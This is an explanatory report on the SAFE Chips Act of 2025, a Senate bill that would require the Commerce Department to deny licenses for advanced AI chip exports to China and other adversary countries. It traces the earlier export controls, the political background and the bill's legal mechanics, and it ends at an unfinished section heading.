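# The SAFE Chips Act of 2025, a Senate Bill to Bar Advanced AI Chip Sales to China

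## How does the United States control AI chip sales to China?

The Secure and Feasible Exports of Chips Act of 2025 (S. 3374), or SAFE Chips Act, is a U.S. Senate bill that would stop sales of advanced AI chips to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Six senators introduced it on 4 December 2025, and Congress has not passed it. As drafted, the U.S. Senate's *SAFE Chips Act of 2025* (2025) would order the Secretary of Commerce to refuse every application to export these chips to those countries and freeze the definition of an advanced chip for 30 months.

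In *Ricketts, Coons Introduce SAFE Chips Act* (2025), the Office of Senator Pete Ricketts described the bill as a way to write the Trump administration's existing limits into law. Those limits were Commerce Department regulations, most less than four years old, and much of the bill's vocabulary comes from them.

The regulations concern a narrow class of hardware. Developers train an AI model by running large amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers. Using the trained model to produce answers, called inference, takes further calculation. Both jobs consist largely of simple arithmetic repeated many times. Graphics processing units (GPUs) do thousands of these operations at once, so they handle the work far faster than the general-purpose processor in a laptop. *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a report by Congress's nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, lists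 GPUs and advanced memory chips among the parts that supply computing power for AI. Training a large model can take thousands of GPUs working together in a data center, so performance depends on the links between chips, and between each chip and its memory, as well as on the speed of each chip.

The American company Nvidia dominates the design of AI chips, and its American rival AMD sells a competing line. In the three months to 26 October 2025, data-center products brought in $51.2 billion of Nvidia's $57.0 billion in revenue (Nvidia, 2025). Contract manufacturers, mostly in Taiwan, make both companies' chips. US export controls still cover these chips through foreign direct product rules, which extend the controls to goods that foreign factories make with American technology, software or equipment.

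### How an export license works

The United States controls AI chip sales to China under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which the SAFE Chips Act would amend. The U.S. Code's *Administration of export controls* requires the President to use that authority through the Secretaries of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, among others. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handles most of the daily work. It writes the export regulations and maintains the Commerce Control List, which identifies sensitive goods by Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips are in ECCN 3A090, and the computers that contain them are in 4A090.

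A company that wants to ship a listed item first checks whether the destination requires an export license, which is government permission to send that item to that buyer or country. If it does, the company applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and names the item, the buyer and the intended use. The bureau's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* then gives it nine days to approve the application, give notice that it intends to deny it, or refer it to other departments. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy may review any application. Defense and State take a particular interest in goods that BIS controls for "regional stability", the category it uses for AI chips.

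Each reviewing department has 30 days to recommend approval or refusal, and BIS treats silence as no objection. If the departments disagree, the chair of an interagency Operating Committee decides. A dissenting department can appeal to a higher committee, then to a board that the Secretary of Commerce chairs, and finally to the President. The application should be settled or referred to the President within 90 days, not counting time spent on steps such as checking whether a foreign buyer is reliable. A license covers only the item, use and parties in the application, and BIS can revoke it without notice.

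The outcome of a license application depends heavily on the review policy that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has set for the item and destination. Officials refuse applications under a policy of denial and weigh each transaction on its facts under case-by-case review. A presumption of denial makes refusal the default, but BIS confirmed in 2023 that officials may still approve individual applications under that standard, the Congressional Research Service notes. The presumption also discourages companies from applying. When BIS moved some chips to case-by-case review in January 2026, it expected about 100 more applications a year for that reason, according to its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

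BIS can change a review policy quickly because ECRA exempts BIS rules from the notice-and-comment procedure that federal agencies normally follow. A rule can take effect on the day it appears in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. BIS can also impose a license requirement on a single company by writing to it, without publishing a rule.

### The controls of 2022 and 2023

During the first Trump administration, BIS mostly targeted particular Chinese companies. It put Huawei and others on the Entity List, which names foreign buyers that cannot receive American goods without a license. A company could escape this kind of control by reorganizing. According to the Congressional Research Service, Huawei sold its Honor phone business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020, BIS did not list the new company, and Honor resumed partnerships with American suppliers.

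Under the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted the chips themselves, whoever the buyer was. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), released on 7 October, created Export Control Classification Numbers (ECCNs) 3A090 and 4A090 and required a license to send any item classified under them to China. The requirement also covered reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and in-country transfers (changes of user within the same country). BIS would review applications for the chips under a presumption of denial.

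The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave mainly military reasons for the controls. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military planning, and run electronic warfare systems, and was using AI to surveil its own citizens. BIS thought that controlling only sales to military buyers would not be enough. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" pushes civilian technology into the armed forces, and BIS argued a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that this made it much harder for officials and exporters to tell which sales would stay civilian.

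The 2022 rules restricted chips that exceeded two limits, one on how fast a chip calculated and one on how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 and H100 exceeded both. Nvidia cut the speed of their chip-to-chip links by a third and offered the modified versions in China as the A800 and H800. The H800 was still useful enough for the Chinese developer DeepSeek to build a language model with it.

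BIS closed this gap with a revision that it announced on 17 October 2023 and put into effect a month later. It dropped the speed of the link from the definition, so slowing the link no longer exempted a chip. It kept the threshold for computing speed but expressed it as total processing performance, which is weighted by the length of the numbers the chip handles. It also added a test of performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the relevant area of the chip. According to BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), exceeding either limit was enough to restrict a chip. Without the density test, a designer could have divided a powerful processor into several small ones, each under the limit, for the buyer to recombine. Export Compliance Daily reported that administration officials said the new criteria would capture the A800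 and H800.

The revision also sorted chips by performance. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, one paragraph of the new 3A090 covered the most powerful data-center chips, and a second covered weaker ones that could still help train large AI systems. For some chips just under the restricted level, an exporter could notify BIS and wait up to 25 days while officials decided whether to require a license application. The revision exempted chips for consumer uses, though exporters had to notify BIS of a few high-end gaming models.

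The presumption of denial also expanded to cover Macau and all 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS began to require a license for sales anywhere in the world to a company if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in one of those places. A Chinese cloud company could no longer buy restricted chips through a subsidiary in Singapore, for example, without a license.

### The H20, from free sale to license

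Nvidia responded to the revision with another set of chips for China, most importantly the H20. The H20 was an H100 with fewer computing cores, which brought its processing performance under the limits. It kept very fast memory, which the 2023 tests did not measure. The Congressional Research Service describes the H20 as optimized for inference and memory bandwidth. It also says that the chips Nvidia and AMD designed for China fell just below the thresholds while still supporting AI development.

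For more than a year, Nvidia could sell the H20 in China without a license, but the 2022 rule still restricted chips bound for Chinese supercomputers, regardless of each chip's performance. *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, an April 2025 news report from Fidelity, describes one group's argument that the Chinese company Tencent had very likely broken that restriction by installing H20s in a facility for training a large model.

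In December 2024, the Biden administration's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) placed controls on sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips depend on. In January 2025, shortly before Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system meant to keep China from obtaining chips or computing power through third countries. The second Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce its new requirements. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the older license requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad had stayed in force throughout.

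The administration had by then tightened the rules on the H20. On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a license to sell the chip to China, and five days later it added that the requirement would last indefinitely. BIS imposed the requirement by notifying the company directly, without changing any published threshold. The government gave no sign of how many licenses, if any, it would grant, and Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Sees $5.5 Billion Hit From Trump China Curbs* (2025) reported the license requirement as a ban. Nvidia had built up stock and placed orders for the chip, which it could no longer ship. It first estimated the cost at $5.5 billion and eventually recorded a charge of $4.5 billion, according to a summary of its accounts by Game Industry Library (2025).

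The government reversed its position that summer. Nvidia said on its August earnings call that officials had begun reviewing H20 license applications in late July, according to AlphaStreet's record of the call. The licenses were granted in August, according to an Nvidia financial filing quoted by Capital Brief. BIS also cleared AMD's equivalent chip, the MI308. The administration said the government would take 15% of the proceeds from both companies' sales. But at the end of August, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said the government had still not published a regulation to put the arrangement into effect (Fortune, 2025).

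The revenue share also raised a legal difficulty. The Constitution forbids the federal government to tax exports, and ECRA forbids BIS to charge fees for considering or issuing a license. The Congressional Research Service pointed to both provisions but did not say that either applied, because the facts of the arrangement were still emerging. The United States had long refused China's requests to bargain over export controls, and some former officials objected that the H20 deal traded a national-security decision for money or trade concessions.

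Very few of the licensed chips reached China. In August, Nvidia told investors it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth if political obstacles cleared. By November, it had reported about $50 million of H20 revenue under the licenses, roughly 0.1% of its data-center revenue for a single quarter. American rules only partly explain the low sales. Chinese regulators raised security concerns about the H20 soon after the United States relented, and according to press reports they urged companies to avoid it. Much of what is public about the licenses comes from Nvidia, because the law requires BIS to keep such information confidential unless releasing it would serve the national interest.

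### What companies could sell on 3 December 2025

The day before the senators introduced their bill, no act of Congress barred American companies from selling a specific chip to China. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the limits. Officials could approve sales of even the most powerful chips, although the regulations set a presumption of denial. The table shows how the rules applied to the main kinds of products and transactions.

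| Product or transaction | Position on 3 December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's A100, H100, H200 and standard Blackwell data-center chips, and the older A800 and H800 | License needed, with a presumption of denial |
| Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 | License needed; BIS had approved some sales |
| Certain chips just below the restricted level | Notice to BIS, which had 25 days to clear the sale or require a license |
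| Chips for consumer uses | Generally exempt, with notice for a few high-end gaming models |
| High-bandwidth memory sold separately | License needed |
| Restricted chips for a Chinese company's subsidiary outside China | License needed, with a presumption of denial |
| Rental of computing time in a data center outside China | Generally open to Chinese customers |

The H200 was a much more powerful chip from the same generation as the H20, and Blackwell was the next generation. A chip too weak to fall into any of these categories could usually go to China without a license, unless the buyer was on the Entity List or the exporter knew the chip was for a military user or a supercomputer.

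## Why did six senators introduce the bill in December 2025?

In the fall of 2025, the Trump administration twice considered letting Nvidia sell China chips much stronger than the H20. President Trump could approve the sales without Congress. The sponsors of the SAFE Chips Act wanted to take away that option before he used it. They introduced their bill on 4 December, a day after news broke that congressional negotiators had dropped another measure on chip sales to China, the GAIN AI Act.

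### The prospect of stronger chips for China

Trump had said earlier in the year that he was open to selling China a downgraded Blackwell chip. In late October, shortly before meeting Xi Jinping in Busan, South Korea, he said he would discuss Blackwell with the Chinese leader. Hawkins and Xiao (2025) wrote in *Nvidia chief still hopes to sell Blackwell chips to China* that Trump's remarks helped make Nvidia the first company worth $5 trillion.

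Most of Trump's senior advisers, including Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, opposed the sales, according to a Wall Street Journal account that Mint carried. Trump did not raise Blackwell with Xi on 30 October. Days later he told CBS's *60 Minutes* that he would not let China buy Nvidia's most advanced chips, according to Roll Call's *Senate measure would support limits on AI chip sales to China* (2025).

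The Busan meeting produced a truce in the trade war. China delayed new controls on its rare earths, which high-tech manufacturers need. The United States postponed for a year a rule extending its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies. Hawkins and Xiao reported that many US officials had feared Trump would also give up chip controls in exchange for a broader deal.

Within three weeks, officials were again discussing whether to let Nvidia sell a chip to China, this time the H200, Bloomberg and Reuters reported on 21 November. *US mulls letting Nvidia sell H200 chips to China* (2025), the Reuters report in The Star, said the Commerce Department was reviewing its policy of barring such sales and put the H200 at about twice the power of the H20. Eastland's *Senators seek to block Nvidia from selling top AI chips to China* cited a calculation by Georgetown University's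 Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the H200's total processing performance was nearly ten times what the 2023 rules allowed for a data-center chip of its performance density.

Lutnick confirmed on 24 November that Trump would make the decision personally. Transport Topics' *Trump Reviews Nvidia's Bid to Sell Chips to China* reported an interview in which Lutnick described the choice. Without stating a preference, he said it was between keeping China dependent on American technology and competing without sharing the best chips.

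Two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts and Andy Kim of New Jersey, wrote to Lutnick on 3 December to oppose the sales. In their letter, which the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published, they noted that the Justice Department had just charged several people with trying to smuggle the same chips to China. Prosecutors had warned that China wanted the chips for military modernization, weapons design and surveillance. The senators also objected to officials making such decisions at donor dinners and in closed meetings with Xi. Kim cosponsored the SAFE Chips Act the next day.

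### The GAIN AI Act

Many of the same lawmakers had spent the fall on a different bill, the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before Chinese ones. Its sponsors, Warren and Indiana Republican Jim Banks, argued that American companies, start-ups and universities were waiting months for chips while factories used scarce capacity to fill Chinese orders.

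The text they filed, which the Congressional Record's *SA 3714* reproduces, set out a procedure for every sale to a country under a comprehensive US arms embargo:

- The seller would announce the planned sale, including the price and quantity.
- American buyers would have at least 15 business days to claim some or all of the chips on the same terms, and the seller would have to give them preference.
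- The seller would certify that it had no backlog of American orders for that chip or a comparable one, that the sale would not foreseeably create one, and that the foreign buyer was not getting a better deal.

BIS would have to refuse any license application without this certification. If a Chinese cloud company ordered 10,000 chips, for example, an American start-up could claim 2,000 of them at the Chinese company's price. But as long as any Americans were waiting for a comparable chip, the backlog test alone would block the whole sale. The measure's definition of a covered chip included a memory-speed test, which the 2023 rules lacked, so it would have covered the H20 as well as stronger chips.

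The GAIN AI Act would still have allowed sales to China once American demand was met. It also included a nonbinding statement that the Commerce Department should deny licenses for the most powerful chips. The SAFE Chips Act would make a similar policy binding.

Banks and Warren attached their measure, the GAIN AI Act, to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defense policy bill. Congress passes an NDAA every year, so lawmakers often use it to carry measures that might not pass alone. The Senate approved its version by 77 votes to 20 on 9 October 2025. That margin is weak evidence of support for chip controls, because senators were voting on the whole defense bill. According to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025), the GAIN AI Act was part of a package of amendments that leaders considered noncontroversial. The House had passed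 its own version a month earlier without the measure, so negotiators from the two chambers had to decide whether to keep it.

The measure divided the technology industry. Microsoft supported it publicly, and officials at Amazon's cloud business privately told Senate staff that they supported it too, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Business Recorder's *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia's exports to China, WSJ reports* (2025). Both companies buy huge numbers of Nvidia chips, and the measure would have put them ahead of Chinese rivals in line for those chips. The AI developer Anthropic and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation also backed it. Meta and Google took no position.

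Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the GAIN AI Act. Nvidia said it was not depriving American customers of chips, so the bill addressed a problem that did not exist. It also said the bill would restrict competition abroad. Some critics outside the industry also thought the bill would do harm. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) argued that the certification requirement would speed up China's own AI efforts and make it harder for American chipmakers to get a fair market price.

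The White House's opposition probably mattered more. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, had been urging Senate Republicans to drop the measure since September. According to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025), the administration worried that the measure would undercut a strategy of selling American chips widely and conflict with its recent deals on sales to China. In November the White House's legislative affairs office joined the effort, and officials called lawmakers including House Majority Leader Steve Scalise. This left the measure's chances "slim to none," according to Axios' *White House moves to block bill restricting AI chip exports* (2025).

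On 3 December, Bloomberg reported that negotiators had left the GAIN AI Act out of the defense bill. The final text, released five days later, omitted the act but included limits on American investment in Chinese technology. Trump signed the defense bill on 18 December. Warren and Banks later worked on a new bill, which Warren called a "re-work" of the GAIN AI Act.

### Jensen Huang's day in Washington

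Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was in Washington when the news broke. He discussed export controls with Trump, then met Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees those controls. Huang called it "wise" to leave out the GAIN AI Act, which he said was even more harmful than Biden's rescinded AI Diffusion Rule. His visit probably did not decide the matter, since the White House had already been pressing Congress for at least two weeks.

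Huang told reporters that he supported export controls and that American companies should get the best chips first. But he said China would no longer accept degraded chips, so the United States should offer the most competitive ones it could. He said he had "no clue" whether China would buy the H200 if Trump approved it.

Not all of the committee's Republicans welcomed the meeting with Huang. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators* (Brown, 2025) quoted Mike Rounds of South Dakota calling the discussion healthy. John Kennedy of Louisiana stayed away because he did not consider Huang an objective source on whether to sell chips to China. The committee's Democrats were not invited. Warren, their senior member, accused Huang of lobbying Republicans in secret and asked him to testify in public.

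### The six sponsors

The senators introduced the SAFE Chips Act the following day. *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*, a Bloomberg report from 3 December carried by Transport Topics, mentioned that lawmakers were already working on the bill, so they had not written it overnight in response to the GAIN AI Act's defeat. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it, and most of them held senior posts in foreign policy, intelligence or trade.

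| Senator | Party and state | Committee role |
|---|---|---|
| Pete Ricketts | Republican, Nebraska | Chairman of the Foreign Relations subcommittee on East Asia |
| Chris Coons | Democrat, Delaware | Senior Democrat on the same subcommittee |
| Tom Cotton | Republican, Arkansas | Chairman of the Intelligence Committee |
| Jeanne Shaheen | Democrat, New Hampshire | Senior Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee |
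| Dave McCormick | Republican, Pennsylvania | Member of the Banking and Foreign Relations Committees |
| Andy Kim | Democrat, New Jersey | Senior Democrat on the Banking subcommittee on national security and international trade |

McCormick also had direct experience with export controls, having run BIS under President George W. Bush. The Senate sent the bill to the Banking Committee, whose Republican members had met Huang the day before.

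Four of the six had already worked together. On 6 November, Coons and Cotton introduced a nonbinding resolution, with McCormick and Shaheen among its cosponsors, that urged the government to keep advanced chips from China. Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Cotton introduce resolution to affirm America's artificial intelligence dominance* (2025) estimated that the United States had between 43 and 120 times as much computing power as China. Even the low end of that range explains why the senators saw chips as the American advantage most worth protecting.

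The sponsors of the SAFE Chips Act made the same argument, saying that China could not make enough good AI chips and depended on smuggling and legal imports from the United States. They argued that refusing to sell would therefore protect the American lead in computing power, and that economic and military strength would increasingly depend on computing power. Shaheen added that selling the chips would surrender a vital advantage, and that the bill would show that Congress was determined to keep democratic countries ahead. Kim said Congress itself had to strengthen export controls. McCormick gave no statement in the press release.

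### Why the sponsors said the bill "codifies" Trump's limits

Ricketts and Cotton both said the bill would write existing policy into law, and Ricketts spoke of "President Trump's current AI chip limitations." None of the three Democrats who gave statements described the bill this way.

The description was partly right. The bill would set its limit just above the chips that BIS was then licensing for China, so it would not block any sales the administration had already approved. But most of the limits dated from the Biden administration, and the Trump administration had relaxed its main addition, the H20 license requirement, within months. For 30 months, the bill would also stop officials from approving an H200 sale or changing the limits, just as Trump was deciding whether to do so. The Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post called the bill a rare effort, led partly by Trump's party, to stop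 him from further loosening technology controls on China.

The wording let Republicans support that effort without openly opposing the President. Their party controlled both chambers, so the bill needed Republican votes. It would then need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto. A Republican could present a vote to codify Trump's limits as support for his policy. Trump's *60 Minutes* interview provided some evidence for this reading. His administration's AI Action Plan, which the November resolution quoted, also called for denying adversaries access to advanced computing power.

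Republicans had already tried to curb chip exports with the GAIN AI Act. Banks promoted it as an "America First" measure, language that Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025) described as designed to appeal to the administration. The White House still opposed the measure.

### First responses

Nvidia responded on the day the senators introduced the bill, also citing Trump's policy. A spokesperson said the AI Action Plan recognized that nonmilitary businesses everywhere should be free to choose American technology. Both sides could cite the plan because it supported selling American AI widely and denying advanced computing to adversaries.

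Greg Allen, an adviser at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called the bill common sense and urged Congress to pass it quickly. He argued that China would try to end its reliance on American technology whatever the United States did, and that selling it chips would only help it do so faster and more easily.

Neither Bloomberg's nor Reuters' report on the bill's introduction included a White House comment. On 8 December, four days after the senators introduced the bill, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China.

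## What would the bill require the Commerce Department to do?

If the SAFE Chips Act had been law on 8 December 2025, the Secretary of Commerce could not have licensed the H200 sales that Trump announced that day. The bill would add one section, 1758A, to the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA). The section begins with an order to the Secretary and a single exclusion. The rest is definitions, which include the rule on when Commerce could change the limits. No agency or court has had to interpret the text, so some of its effects have to be inferred.

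### The order to refuse licenses

From the day the bill became law, the Secretary would have to require an export license for every covered sale and then "deny any application for such a license," which would effectively ban these sales. The drafters probably used the license system because ECRA already penalizes shipping a controlled item without a license.

The order would cover reexports and in-country transfers as well as exports. For example, if a company in Beijing had lawfully bought Nvidia A800s before the 2023 controls and wanted to sell them to a company in Shanghai, the sale would be an in-country transfer, and Commerce would have to refuse it.

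BIS's own rules give officials more discretion than the bill would. Under the main regulation on these chips, eCFR's *Regional stability*, as it stood in June 2026, officials reviewed applications to sell some advanced chips to China, including the H200, case by case. They reviewed the rest under a presumption of denial.

Under the SAFE Chips Act, the Departments of Defense, State and Energy would have no discretion in reviewing an application. An appeal to the President would probably make no difference either, because a President cannot authorize the Secretary of Commerce to do what a statute forbids.

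ECRA already contains one order of this kind. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary must refuse a license for any activity that would make a "material contribution" to nuclear explosives, missiles, or chemical or biological weapons, among other things. But officials first have to judge whether the contribution is material. Under the SAFE Chips Act, they would only have to establish what the product was, where it was going and who was buying it, without judging whether the sale would cause harm.

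The bill could also block sales of high-bandwidth memory to foreign-owned factories in China, which BIS rules favor approving. BIS lists this memory under 3A090, and the bill covers any product classified there, so Commerce would apparently have to refuse these sales unless the memory qualified for the bill's exclusion. The sponsors may not have intended this, since the summary from Senator Pete Ricketts's office mentions only chips.

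### Which countries and companies the order would reach

The bill takes its list of "foreign adversary" countries from a law that restricts Pentagon purchases of certain magnets and metals from North Korea, China, Russia and Iran. The bill adds Hong Kong and Macau by name. BIS already treats Hong Kong as part of China for export purposes, but its regulations list Macau separately.

BIS's controls on AI chips cover more countries than the bill would, because they apply to every country under a US arms embargo. Belarus, for example, would stay under a presumption of denial. Commerce could not add countries to the bill's list or remove them. If Congress later changed the purchasing law, the chip ban would probably change with it. The bill ties some of its technical definitions to the day before enactment but puts no such date on the country list.

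The order would also cover Chinese companies abroad. It would apply to a buyer in any country if the buyer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in one of the listed places. BIS already requires a license for sales to these buyers, and under the order it would have to refuse one. The table shows how the wording would probably apply to several sales of a covered data-center chip.

| Buyer | Likely result under the bill |
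|---|---|
| An American bank, for its data center in Shanghai | Refusal, because the chip would go to China |
| A Chinese cloud company's subsidiary in Germany | Refusal, because the parent has its headquarters in China |
| A Malaysian company, for a data center in Malaysia that rents computing time to Chinese customers | Outside the bill, though BIS rules could still require a license |
| A Singaporean company with a Chinese minority shareholder | Outside the bill, though BIS rules could still require a license |
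| A company in Belarus with no Chinese, Russian, Iranian or North Korean parent | Outside the bill, but under BIS's presumption of denial |

The bill does not define "headquarters" or "ultimate parent company." A business that began in China and moved its head office to Singapore could argue that the ban no longer applied to it. Commerce would then have to decide whether the move was real, and the bill provides no test.

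### The exclusion for chips outside data centers

The ban would not apply to a chip, or a product containing one, that is "not designed or marketed for data centers." It would still cover a processor that Nvidia designed for gaming computers but advertised to data-center operators.

The exclusion depends on the use the manufacturer intended and advertised, not the buyer's plans. If a Chinese company bought thousands of gaming cards to install in a data center, the bill would still treat them as gaming cards. BIS could stop the sale under its own rules, because the exclusion only exempts these products from the bill's mandatory refusal.

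### What would change after 30 months

The bill's order to deny licenses has no end date. In the text that the U.S. Senate published, it applies "on and after" the date of enactment, and only another act of Congress could end it. Some readers take the bill to be a 30-month ban, and the sponsors' own summary encourages this reading by describing an order to deny licenses "for a period not less than 30 months."

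The SAFE Chips Act has no sunset clause. The No Technology for Terror Act, a 2024 law on exports to Iran, has one that ends the law's authority after seven years, according to the U.S. Code.

After 30 months, Commerce would be allowed, but not required, to change the technical limits that define an advanced chip. If it did nothing, the original limits would stay in force. It could lower the limits to cover weaker chips, or raise them so far that the order to refuse licenses would remain in force but apply to almost no chips.

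Commerce could then update the limits, but it would first need a majority vote of the End-User Review Committee and would have to brief Congress. It would make the change through a notice in the Federal Register. This process is stricter than the one in the sponsors' summary, which states that the executive branch could update the limits "as it sees fit."

Commerce might have to change more than the bill's numerical limits to loosen the restrictions, because a chip counts as advanced if it meets either of two definitions. The first covers any chip that BIS classifies under 3A090, 4A090 or a related entry, or that is "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" to a product in those entries. The second covers any chip that meets at least one of six numerical tests in the bill. If Commerce raised all six numbers to allow sales of the H200, BIS would still list the chip under 3A090, so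 Commerce would still have to refuse the license. It would probably have to rewrite the control list as well, unless government lawyers decided that the power to modify "technical parameters" covered both definitions.

The same structure would protect the limits during the first 30 months. BIS could still edit 3A090, but removing the H200 from that entry would have no effect while the chip exceeded the statute's limits.

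### The End-User Review Committee

The committee that would vote on new limits already exists but does a different job. BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* lists its members as representatives of the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Commerce chairs it. The committee decides which foreign organizations go on the Entity List and on a similar list of military buyers. It also manages a list of trusted foreign buyers, called validated end users, that can receive certain items without a separate license for each shipment.

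The committee's present voting rules make it easier to restrict trade than to relax a restriction. A majority can put a company on the Entity List, but taking one off requires a unanimous vote. BIS's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748* likewise requires a unanimous vote to approve a trusted buyer but only a majority to withdraw approval. The SAFE Chips Act would let a simple majority either tighten or loosen its limits on chips. The committee could therefore loosen the limits for all of China with fewer votes than it now needs to take one company off the Entity List.

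With four departments voting, a majority would be three, so Commerce would need the votes of two other departments to change the limits. Neither Defense, State nor Energy could block a change alone. If the Treasury took part, three votes out of five would be enough.

Under the bill, Commerce could not change the chip limits unless the committee voted to approve the change. This would be a new power for the committee, whose proposals for other changes to the export regulations are currently only recommendations. The committee could not force a change to the limits, because the bill leaves the final step to the Secretary.

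It is unclear whether a department that lost the vote could appeal. In disputes over the Entity List, a losing department can take the matter to two higher committees and then to the President. The SAFE Chips Act requires a majority vote of the End-User Review Committee, which suggests that a decision by a higher body or the President could not replace that vote. This may matter little in practice, because the members represent departments whose heads answer to the President, so a determined President could probably obtain the votes. The bill also would not stop the administration from changing the committee's membership and procedures, which are set by BIS regulations.

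### What Commerce would have to tell Congress

At least 30 days before publishing new limits, the Secretary would have to brief the Senate Banking Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The briefing would have to include:

- a description of the planned change;
- the date on which Commerce expected to publish it;
- a detailed justification of why it was in the national interest;
- an assessment of how the change and the resulting sales to China would affect the capabilities of leading Chinese AI companies and alter China's military, cyber or other offensive capabilities;
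- an analysis of how, and to what extent, the United States would keep its advantage in computing over China.

These requirements would apply to every change, including one that tightened the limits. They ask for nothing specific about Russia, Iran or North Korea.

ECRA already requires the President to notify the same two committees before amending the export regulations and to explain the reasons, according to the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024). The bill would add a minimum notice period and much more demanding requirements for what the notice must contain. It would not give the committees a vote. Members who disliked the plan could object publicly, hold a hearing or try to pass a law within the 30 days, but Commerce could still publish the change.

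### When the limits could first have changed

Suppose the bill had become law on 4 December 2025, the day the senators introduced it. Commerce would have had to refuse every covered application from that day. The 30 months would have ended on 4 June 2028, a Sunday, and the Federal Register does not normally publish at weekends. The fastest schedule would probably have looked like this:

1. In early April 2028, one of the departments proposes new limits and Commerce circulates the proposal to the End-User Review Committee. The committee normally votes on proposals for its existing lists within 30 days, and it might follow the same timetable here.
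2. By Friday, 5 May, the committee approves the new limits by majority vote and the Secretary briefs the two congressional committees.
3. On Monday, 5 June, Commerce publishes the new limits in the Federal Register.

This schedule assumes that the vote and the briefing could take place before the 30 months ended. The bill sets a starting date for the power to modify the limits, but it does not clearly state whether those steps could come earlier. If Commerce had waited until 5 June to hold the vote and give the briefing, it could have published the new limits on 5 July at the earliest.

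On either schedule, the original limits would have lasted until the final eight months of Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. But the 30 months would start only when the bill became law. If the same text were enacted in December 2026, the limits could not change until June 2029, under the next President.

### What the text leaves out

The bill has no waiver, though Congress often lets officials set aside a restriction in unusual cases. Two closely related laws have waivers. The military purchasing law that supplies the bill's list of countries lets defense officials accept banned materials when national security requires it. The No Technology for Terror Act lets the Secretary of Commerce waive its requirements in the national interest after reporting to Congress. Under the SAFE Chips Act, a President could not, for example, offer China a limited number of H200s in trade talks, even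 in return for something the United States badly needed.

ECRA lets Commerce create exceptions to licensing requirements. An exception normally allows a company to ship without applying for a license, so there would be no application to deny. An administration might try to use this power as another way around the ban, but it would probably fail. The bill would order the Secretary to require a license for these particular chips, and courts usually give a specific command priority over an older, general power. Still, the drafters did not expressly rule out exceptions, and adding a sentence to do so would have settled the question.

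The bill also does not expressly cancel licenses that Commerce has already issued. It orders the Secretary to deny applications, and a company with a valid license does not need to apply again. Such a company could probably keep shipping until its license ran out, unless Commerce used its existing power to suspend or revoke the license. An application still under review on the day of enactment would probably fail, because the Secretary would have to deny "any application." The gap for existing licenses mattered little on 4 December 2025, when the chips that BIS was licensing for China fell below the bill's limits. It would matter more once Commerce had licensed stronger chips.

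The text also does not mention remote use. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* describes an export mainly as sending an item out of the United States, and the bill relies on this concept and the related concepts of reexport and in-country transfer. When a Chinese company rents time on chips in a Malaysian data center, the chips stay in the same building with the same owner, so on the most natural reading, the bill would not cover the rental. It would, however, stop the company from buying the same chips for its own Malaysian data center.

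The bill defines total processing performance and performance density by reference to the control list as it stood on the day before enactment. It does not define DRAM bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth, although three of its six numerical tests use one or both. BIS's 2026 rules define total DRAM bandwidth, but the bill would not require Commerce to use that definition. Officials would therefore have some room to decide how to measure a chip close to the bandwidth limits.

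The bill creates no way to make the Secretary of Commerce comply. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) exempts most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge federal agencies in court. If a Secretary approved a forbidden sale, a competitor or advocacy group might struggle to get a judge to hear the case. Because of ECRA's confidentiality rule, the public might not even learn of the approval. To enforce the ban, Congress would have to rely mainly on hearings and its control of the department's budget.

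### Could Commerce still tighten the controls?

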